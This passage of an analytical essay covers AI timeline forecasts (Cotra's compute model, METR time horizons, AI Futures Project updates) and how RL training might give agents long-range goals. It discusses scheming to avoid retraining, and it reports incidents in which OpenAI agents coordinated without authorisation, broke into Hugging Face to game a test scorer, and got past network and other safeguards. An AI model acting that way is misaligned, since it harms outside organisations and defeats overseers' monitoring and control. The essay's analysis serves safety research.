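The ten-year change can't be fully separated into the effects of the lower bar and the shorter horizon, because the lower bar was much of Cotra's reason for expecting a shorter horizon. Her 2020 model does allow a rough estimate of how much the horizon could contribute. At the growth rates she expected after 2025, cutting the horizon by a factor of 1,000 makes the date about eight years earlier, and going from 32 seconds to one makes it another four years earlier. Someone who had been certain of the medium range and became certain of a one-second horizon would therefore make their date about 12 years earlier. Cotra had spread her probability over all the ranges from the start, so her change in horizon probably had a much smaller effect.

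### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

Most discussion of the forecast's error has been about a different input, the growth of effective compute, which is the computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this growth between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's training to match the newer one. The definition assumes they use the algorithms of the older model's time, with about three months of adaptation.

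In 2025 John Crox compared forecasters' growth estimates with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten draws on his comparison and finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. She greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, expecting 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. She had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's data |
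|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computation (the expected figure is implied by the other two) | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Some of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra's model did not include.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not do so for a transformative model that did not exist yet.

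Even without this adjustment, Cotra would have expected efficiency to grow by only 68% a year. Growth of 200% a year means that the computation needed halves every seven and a half months. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the savings on matching AlexNet, an easy task, while harder tasks still left a lot of room for improvement. Signs of the problem had appeared by 2022, when a reader of her update asked about newer data in which efficiency doubled every year.

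### How much is left for the horizon to explain

A simplified version of the forecast shows how the two errors interact. Suppose developers start in 2020 with 10^23 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-3, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. The table gives the year they would reach the middle requirement for each of Cotra's ranges.

| Range | Training requirement | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
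|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 2035 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 3 × 10^37 FLOP | 2046 | 2034 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Correcting the growth rate brings the medium-range date forward by about ten years. Moving from the medium range to the short one brings it forward by about five and a half years at the old growth rate, but only three at the new one. The horizon therefore explains less of the error if one corrects the growth rate first.

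Astral Codex Ten goes further and argues that the horizon hardly matters. It reasons that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. It adds that the differences between horizons look small next to the forecast's span of about 12 orders of magnitude. The first point is right about the average, but the second is less convincing, since going from a second to a year adds seven and a half orders of magnitude, more than half of the 12. Anyone who took the long horizons seriously in 2020 had a good reason to expect a later date.

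In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach, in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Better growth figures are therefore enough to produce a date close to what many forecasters now expect, without any change to the horizon. But nobody has built transformative AI yet, so the date can only be compared with current opinion, which could also be wrong.

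The two errors are hard to separate even in principle. With a term A for algorithmic efficiency, Cotra's formula becomes:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α / A

Halving the effective horizon, H, has the same effect as doubling algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose a developer combines pretraining with a little RL and produces an agent that can do day-long tasks, using a thousandth of the compute that direct practice would have needed. One forecaster could conclude that the effective horizon was a thousand times shorter than expected, and another that algorithms had become a thousand times more efficient. METR's definition of effective compute supports the second description because it counts every improvement in method.

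Epoch AI's figure of threefold yearly growth may include such savings, depending on the task used to measure it. A figure based on predicting text would leave them out, because that task gives feedback at every token regardless of the algorithm. To measure the savings separately, researchers would have to train similar models for the same long tasks, some mostly on short feedback and others by direct practice, but probably nobody would pay to train the second group.

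The number of parameters, P, is also uncertain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be about as large as the brain. If a much smaller model is enough, the 2020 requirement was too high whatever the horizon. Algorithmic progress can therefore account for most of the error in the date, but this doesn't show that Cotra's horizons were right.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also criticised Cotra for using single values rather than probability distributions for the rates at which algorithms improved and computation got cheaper. This made the whole model overconfident. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

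### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast task time horizons directly in January 2026. The longest measured 50% horizon was then about five hours, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called these forecasts much too conservative.

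Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of about 12 hours by February. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least once in six attempts, including four that it completed every time. Twelve hours was only half her median forecast, but she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace. If the second-hand report that GPT-6 Astra can do about a working week's work is accurate, the horizon had reached the top of her original range by September.

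She erred mostly by extrapolating from the wrong period. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, adjusted somewhat for the possibility that growth had sped up. She later calculated what each published trend would have implied, starting from five hours.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
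| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra concluded that she would have done better to use the previous year alone. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours. Reaching that from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February requires three doublings in just under 11 months, so her guess amounts to the 3.5-month trend applied to a newer starting point. METR might not be able to measure a horizon that long, since she doubted that her colleagues could build enough difficult tasks in time.

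Cotra also questioned whether horizons of this length would still be meaningful. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging a single failing test, but a team can often finish a month-long project faster by writing a design document and working on the parts separately. She suspects that most software projects lasting many months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning work to the others.

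She doesn't expect this to work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But the argument is very different from her reasoning in 2020, when she thought a model might need years of subjective experience per data point. If few tasks are inherently a year long, a model has less to learn from training on data points of that length. Her possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

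### From a horizon to a date

To use METR's trend in a forecast of automation, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is needed. The AI Futures Project took this approach for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and for the AI Futures Model that followed. If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

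Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. The table compares METR's latest doubling time with its original one of seven months. *METR Time Horizons* considers a possible return to the original doubling time.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 3.6 months | At seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
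| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 31 months | 60 months |

Two forecasters who accept the same measured horizon of 16 hours can disagree by four years about when agents will reach the required horizon. One thinks a working month is enough and the recent pace will continue, so they expect it within 12 months. The other thinks three years of work is required and the older pace will return, so they expect it in 60 months.

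Forecasters set the required horizon by judgment, and they have revised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, at first required an 80% horizon of three years for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while his colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

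The reduction from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or nearly nine months at his old doubling time and about six at his new one. The faster doubling time probably made more difference. From Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours, reaching one working year takes nine doublings, or 49 months at the old pace and 36 at the new one. No measurement prompted the reduction to one year, and METR's data could not have shown that one year was a better choice than three.

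The forecast date also depends heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after about 19 months and three working years after about 21. It reaches any finite length within 36 months. On such a trend, the choice between one year and three hardly affects the date.

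### Forecasting from speed-ups instead

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder needed, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their third method used the revenue of the leading AI company.

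The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, where an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

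The target matters less here than in the time-horizon method. Using the project's full-model target of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. But the measurements are worse. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues chose longer doubling times, partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. With a two-month doubling time, Kokotajlo's other estimates would give an Automated Coder in less than nine months.

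The authors also judged that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the pace described in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply because of a new estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

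The main evidence that METR could publish was a series of benchmark scores, combined into Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that covers AI risk, the series included three internal models better than any Anthropic had released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of it.

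Ord read the scores differently, arguing that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he argued, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were just the public part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion.

This is difficult to settle because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research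 group says*. His reason is plausible, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

METR also checked Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report of August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers, so the public statement was correct, but readers could easily have thought it meant something much lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low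 but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has crossed the threshold.

A doubled pace of improvement does not necessarily mean that the doubling time for horizons has halved. METR based its public estimate on an index of benchmark scores, and horizons may grow by a different factor for each point on the index. Both measures also rely on tasks with clear answers, so neither shows whether work with slow or unclear feedback has sped up as much.

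### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project made the largest published revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, though three months before the update they had judged events to be behind that scenario.

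All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasters did not list time horizons among their methods for these forecasts. One method extrapolates "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI and gives late 2027. A third uses employees' reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely heavily on data about one company, much of it from the company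 itself. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he updated strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards the view that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power.

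Davidson considers each stage of a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces still more capable models. METR's findings suggest that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate gain in capability led to a large increase in useful labour. The second stage depends on whether extra labour helps when computing power for experiments is limited. A roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that this shortage makes extra labour almost worthless, but the shortage could still become a serious limit later. On the third stage, he notes that part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through RL, so research effort may produce slightly more than he had assumed.

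Davidson therefore thinks runaway acceleration may or may not happen. But he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even if it did not keep accelerating.

Evidence from other companies somewhat supports slower forecasts. Mother Jones reports that when OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main public one, it found only a small increase in the pace of its own progress. Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors for part of the period, and a company that is catching up can improve quickly even if the best models aren't improving any faster. Recent gains also came with huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue.

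Many forecasts are later than the AI Futures Project's. According to Astral Codex Ten, current opinions on when artificial general intelligence will arrive range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect today's approach to AI to fail.

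## When agents trained by reinforcement learning become dangerous

A forecast of when AI will automate research does not directly predict when agents could do serious harm against their developers' wishes, because such harm might require abilities that research doesn't, or goals that a good research assistant never acquires. But if long-horizon training had required as much compute as Cotra's 2020 formula implied, that would have been a reason to expect dangerous agents to arrive late.

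### The argument from training cost

The argument has three premises:

- An agent can do serious harm on its own initiative only if it can plan over long periods.
- Developers can produce this kind of planning only through RL on long episodes.
- RL on long episodes takes more computation than developers will be able to afford for many years.

Together, the premises imply a long period in which agents are useful for short tasks and fairly harmless. One critic of Cotra's later work on AI takeover reasoned similarly, and thought that an AI would need significant breakthroughs to do several key steps of scientific research, because people find it hard to give good feedback on those steps, rewards are sparse and episodes could be extremely long.

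The argument works only if all three premises are true. If a forecaster gives each one a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is about 34%. If any premise is false, the cost of training is no longer a reason to expect the danger to come late, though this doesn't in itself make agents dangerous.

The premises concern only the ability to plan. Goals distant enough to make a long plan worthwhile need separate evidence.

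### Long plans without year-long training

The premise that training on long episodes is too expensive may still be true. Developers gave agents horizons of many hours mostly through pretraining and RL on shorter tasks, so they did not have to run a trillion long episodes. But the premise that long plans require training on long episodes has failed, at least for software. Agents can do weeks of easily checked programming, while the longest training episodes in published accounts last about two days of subjective time.

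A newer OpenAI model is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI writes that such models may act over "hours, days, or even weeks", but does not give the length of the training episodes. The model could be another case of training on short episodes carrying over to long tasks, or a sign that developers have started training on long episodes.

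Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a scale for this kind of progress before METR had measured any horizons. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects and answering trivia questions. Ngo also predicted that about 2.75 years later, around the end of 2025, the best people would still be better than neural networks at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days".

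That prediction was fairly accurate. At the end of 2025, the longest measured task time horizon was about six hours. By July 2026, however, a group of OpenAI agents had worked together for several days.

Ngo's scale counts a model as a 12-hour AGI only if it beats most experts at most kinds of thinking, so a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is not enough. The models of 2026 rank much lower on his scale. But an agent doesn't need such general ability to do harm, since it can break into a computer system without being able to write a good novel.

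Agents lag in some abilities that a long hostile plan would require. In METR's open-ended challenges of June 2026, they were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an adversary. Developers may need longer or more realistic training to improve these skills. The premise that long plans require long training could therefore still be true of conflict with people, even though it failed for programming.

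### How much a long-term strategy helps

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that an AI with long-term plans would have no overwhelming advantage. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone carries them out. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields where the work can be judged on its merits, including software engineering and hacking, but they expect its intelligence to help much less with such strategies.

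Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is chaotic, so even a very intelligent planner can't predict far ahead. For example, if the error in a forecast doubles every day, someone with measurements 1,000 times as precise can predict only about ten days further. They therefore think the relevant contest is between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

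Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, while doctors averaged 7.4, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-term leadership depends less on intelligence. In a reply to the essay, a reader objected that leaders also need experience and other kinds of ability, and that companies do not always choose the best candidate. The high pay could even mean that small differences in a leader's ability are worth a lot. In the same data, average scores rise from 5.8 for executives of the smallest companies to 6.7 for those of the largest. One would expect this if larger companies gained more from a clever leader, though they may simply be able to attract one.

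Chaos also limits some strategies more than others. An agent can't reliably choose its first move today for the effect it will have on its twentieth move next year. But money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful in most possible futures, so an agent has reason to acquire them even if it can't predict which future will occur.

The reader's other objection is that people's AI assistants might join in bad behaviour by other AI if they share the same faults. If AI is better than people at short tasks, people will have to rely on these assistants to detect and contain such behaviour. Barak and Edelman propose limiting this danger by giving AI systems separate, measurable jobs. For example, one might write code while another gets credit for finding bugs in it. This works less well if the agents can gain more by cooperating than by doing their separate jobs.

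Short-term agents could still pose many risks, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge, but they say that such systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". Whether developers can rely on that depends on how training shapes goals.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

In 2022, Cotra considered this question in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* using a hypothetical model called Alex. RL trains Alex to maximise its discounted rewards up to the end of the current episode, so nothing that happens later affects the total. Alex could still care about what happens after the episode, because models with different goals can behave identically in training, as the two agents that wrote the same five-hour program did.

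Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines how an agent might come to care about what happens after an episode. In one example, an agent can spend a ten-minute episode collecting ten gold coins, or it can collect eight and use the remaining time to set up a machine that will produce 50 coins after the episode ends. An agent that wants coins within the episode gets a reward of ten, while one that wants coins over all time builds the machine and gets eight, so training pushes against the second agent's goal.

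But training pushes against the long-range goal only if the agent has a chance to give up coins during the episode for more coins later. If nothing it does in the episode can produce coins later, an agent with the long-range goal and an agent that cares only about the episode both collect ten coins, and training favours neither. Goals do not normally come with a time limit, so an agent that has learned to want coins might still want them after the ten minutes end. Developers can try to prevent this by offering the agent later gains and penalising it for giving up current reward to get them.

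This remedy may stop working once an agent understands how developers are training it. An agent that wants coins over all time may realise that leaving two coins behind will cause training to change its goal. It then has a reason to collect all ten now and wait for a better opportunity. Carlsmith calls this "scheming", which means performing well in training in order to gain power later. The agent would also pass the developers' tests for the same reason.

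One argument for expecting scheming is that many long-range goals would motivate good performance in training, while relatively few short-range goals would. But the number of such goals doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. An agent with a distant goal has to work out in every episode why doing the task well will help it. An agent that just wants to do the task well can skip that reasoning, so training might favour the simpler motive. The reader who replied to Barak and Edelman put the chance at about 25% that scheming becomes a serious problem, resistant to simple fixes, soon enough to matter.

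Rohin Shah, who leads work on advanced AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, doubts that agents will acquire long-range goals by default. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would not do RL on year-long episodes, but perhaps "over a week or a month at most". He expects a model trained this way to look for any way to get a high score by the end of that period, and says it would need a much longer-term goal to want to take over the world. He thinks deception learned on short tasks could plausibly generalise to long ones, but he has not seen an argument that shows this is the most likely result.

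Episode length still matters in his view. An agent that wants a high score by the end of the week may attempt anything that would raise its score by then. If developers lengthen the episode to a month, the agent can consider plans that take a month, even if it still cares about nothing that happens after the episode ends.

Cotra argues that once many copies of Alex become powerful enough, they could give themselves the highest possible reward by seizing control. If each copy cares only about its current episode, a takeover would make sense only if it could succeed before that episode ends. A slower takeover would require agents that also care about later episodes, or about something other than reward.

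### Late feedback on short episodes

Training could favour distant goals even without long episodes, because developers can reward the results of a short episode long after it ends. The cost argument leaves out this possibility. In a discussion of Cotra's essay, one reader expected Alex to care mostly about the near future, because developers would prefer quick training. Another participant replied that developers could give Alex a provisional reward at once and revise it as they learned more. The final reward for an hour-long episode could then depend on events months later.

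Basing rewards on later outcomes adds little to the cost of training, since the model does not have to keep running while developers wait for them. In the five-hour programming job, for example, a company could reward the agent as soon as the tests pass, then lower the reward if users abandon the program within three months. The job would still take five hours, but training would favour choices that keep people using the program for those three months.

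Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural unit of work such as one job or one game, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pushes the model to improve results. In this example, the intuitive episode lasts five hours and the incentivized one three months. Training could therefore still have produced agents with long-range goals, even if developers could never have afforded the computation for long intuitive episodes.

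Developers might also encourage long-range goals by accident when they punish misbehaviour. Cotra expects that if Alex tried and failed to seize control, its developers would give the attempt a large negative reward and train Alex on similar situations. Alex might then learn not to seek control, or it might learn to avoid only actions that people could detect and punish later, which would make it more patient.

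Suppose that 90% of an agent's possible dispositions initially lead it to falsify results in ways that developers discover a month later, 5% make it honest, and 5% make it behave well only until it can no longer be punished. If each round of retraining removes nine-tenths of the falsifying dispositions and leaves the others alone, each of the other two kinds makes up about 46% of what remains after two rounds. Developers would see the rate of falsified results fall from 90% to about 8%, but they would not know which kind of disposition the agent had. The calculation assumes that behaving well only until punishment is impossible was among the possible dispositions from the beginning, which may not be true of a particular model.

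In the exchange over Barak and Edelman's essay, some participants thought companies would find the real cause of an AI's dishonesty, because a dishonest AI would hurt its user's business just as a dishonest employee would. Companies are more likely to find the cause when the harm appears early and affects the company itself. If punishing the visible behaviour stops the immediate harm, a company has less reason to keep looking.

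Developers can instead limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed one such method, MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). An overseer judges whether each step looks useful for the longer task, and training rewards the step based on that judgment instead of the eventual result.

A programming agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning might write weak tests in its first hour so that its code will pass them in the fifth. With MONA, the later success adds nothing to the reward for writing the tests, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare the deception. The agent can still work on a five-hour program as long as the overseer approves of sensible steps. But it may never learn a strategy that would produce good results if the overseer fails to recognise its value.

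### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the agents did and why. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

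Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had given each agent its own isolated environment. Within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent several days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it.

About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and the group exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. At least one agent refused to take part and called the attack malicious, according to a passage a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report.

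The number of agents matters as much as the duration. If all 1,200 agents had worked around the clock for seven days, they would have done about 200,000 hours of work, or 100 working years at 2,000 hours each. The true total was probably lower, and much of the work may have been repetitive. But because the agents shared what they found, one could continue from another's results. A group can therefore carry out a longer project than any of its members could manage alone. A forecaster who looks only at a single agent's time horizon will overlook this.

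Anthropic also disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Neither company had told its agents to harm these victims, but people outside the companies bore some of the consequences.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's long-running model caused problems in ordinary internal use too. In one case, OpenAI asked it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and to report its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model followed those instead and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network. Earlier models had given up on the public submission when they met the same restrictions.

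Persistence can turn a small chance of getting past a safeguard into a large one. An agent with a 2% chance of finding a weakness in every ten minutes of searching succeeds in 2% of runs if it gives up after ten minutes, but in about 70% if it keeps searching for ten hours. The more persistent agent may have the same goal and be no better at finding weaknesses.

In another case, the model learned that other systems had solved its assigned problem, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, the model got around the safeguard. It openly told the user what it was doing, which one would not expect from an agent hiding a long-range plan.

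OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing track of a restriction in each hour, it has a 63% chance of losing track of it within 100 hours. It could then break a rule it would have followed on the first day, without having acquired a new goal. Practice on longer runs would make an agent safer in this respect.

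OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and tested the new safeguards on a small set of earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity, including an unsuccessful attempt to reach other employees' machines without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Its post appeared a week after the Hugging Face hack ended but does not discuss it, so the reported improvement applies only to internal use of this model.

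### What the incidents show about long-range goals

The incidents are strong evidence against the premise that serious harm requires long-range planning. When agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's longest measured task time horizon was at least 16 hours, and the agents' effort lasted days. The incidents should have surprised anyone who thought that harmful agents would require training on year-long data points.

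A forecast that agents will be harmless until they can take over the world overlooks many kinds of serious harm that need much less planning. The premise could still hold if it covered only irreversible harm, such as AI taking power from people. The hack was far from that, and investigators could examine it within weeks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last, while stressing that this is a personal view.

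The incidents are much weaker evidence of long-range goals. Agents aiming for a high score on the current test had an obvious reason to find out how the scorer worked, and the unauthorised NanoGPT submission followed from an instruction the model had read. This behaviour is close to what Shah predicted for agents trained on relatively short episodes. It also resembles the cheating METR found when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol, although the consequences of these incidents were much worse.

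An agent with a hidden long-range goal might even have been less likely to take part than one without, because getting caught could lead to retraining. Harmful behaviour is evidence of long-range goals only if agents with such goals are more likely to behave that way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially gives a 10% chance that an agent has such a goal. If agents with long-range goals would join an attack like this 30% of the time and agents without them 60% of the time, seeing the agent join should lower the estimate to about 5%. If both kinds would join equally often, the estimate should stay at 10%.

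The absence of openly long-range behaviour is not very reassuring either, because an AI might, as Shah acknowledges, avoid suspicious behaviour until it knew it had enough power to succeed. The agent that refused to join the attack was probably following its training not to do harm, but an agent waiting for enough power could also have refused.

The agents' own accounts of their motives also call for some caution. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. METR's conclusion about the main motive could be right for the group as a whole but wrong for some agents.

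The evidence would be clearer if agents gave up reward on their current task for something that was useful only after the task ended. For example, an agent might accept a low score to keep its access after the test, or leave help for later copies of itself that could not improve its own result. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If the runs that reinforced it used only short episodes, developers could not prevent similar behaviour just by avoiding long episodes.

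Researchers could test the effect of episode length more directly by training copies of one model on similar tasks that last an hour, a day or a week. They could then offer each copy a choice between more reward now and a larger benefit after the episode. If the copies trained on longer episodes chose the later benefit more often, episode length would probably have affected their goals. OpenAI's comparison with earlier models can't show this, because the newer model may differ in ability and training as well as in how long it works. Even with a careful experiment, researchers could miss the effect if the model recognised the choice as a test.

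### Three dates a forecast might mean

A forecast of when RL-trained agents become dangerous could refer to when they first cause harmful incidents, when they can carry out long plans against opposition, or when they pursue long-range goals of their own. Growth in task time horizons affects each of these dates differently.

Harmful incidents have already happened. Longer horizons probably made them happen sooner, because agents that keep working at an obstacle have more chances to do something their developers did not intend. How often incidents happen also depends on how many agents are running, what they can access and how well people monitor them. Developers could therefore make incidents rarer even as horizons grow, or more common by giving the same agents access to more systems.

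The ability to carry out long plans is closest to what METR measures, so METR's results should most directly move its forecast date earlier. But METR's tasks mostly lack an opponent. An agent that can write software for a month may still be unable to deceive people for a month, or to recover when they discover part of its plan. A long time horizon on programming tasks is good evidence that the compute needed for year-long training no longer prevents agents from carrying out long plans, but it doesn't show that they have all the skills a hostile plan would need.

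Growth in task time horizons could affect when agents develop long-range goals, although the horizons do not measure such goals. Companies that use agents for month-long projects will want to reward results that take months to judge, and agents that understand more about the world will also understand more about their own training. Either change could make long-range goals more likely, but better oversight of individual steps could make them less likely even as agents take on longer work.

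If such goals do appear, they may not take much RL to produce. With only a few bits of information, RL can select among dispositions a model has already learned from text, and stories contain many characters with long-term ambitions. Shah thinks that in some cases of apparent scheming, current models are role-playing a fictional evil AI without competently pursuing its goal. Whether further training would make such a role stable is a separate question from whether developers can afford long episodes.

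A deliberate, long-running attempt by AI to take power would require both the ability and the goal, so its earliest possible date is the later of the two:

date of possible takeover = max(date of ability, date of goal)

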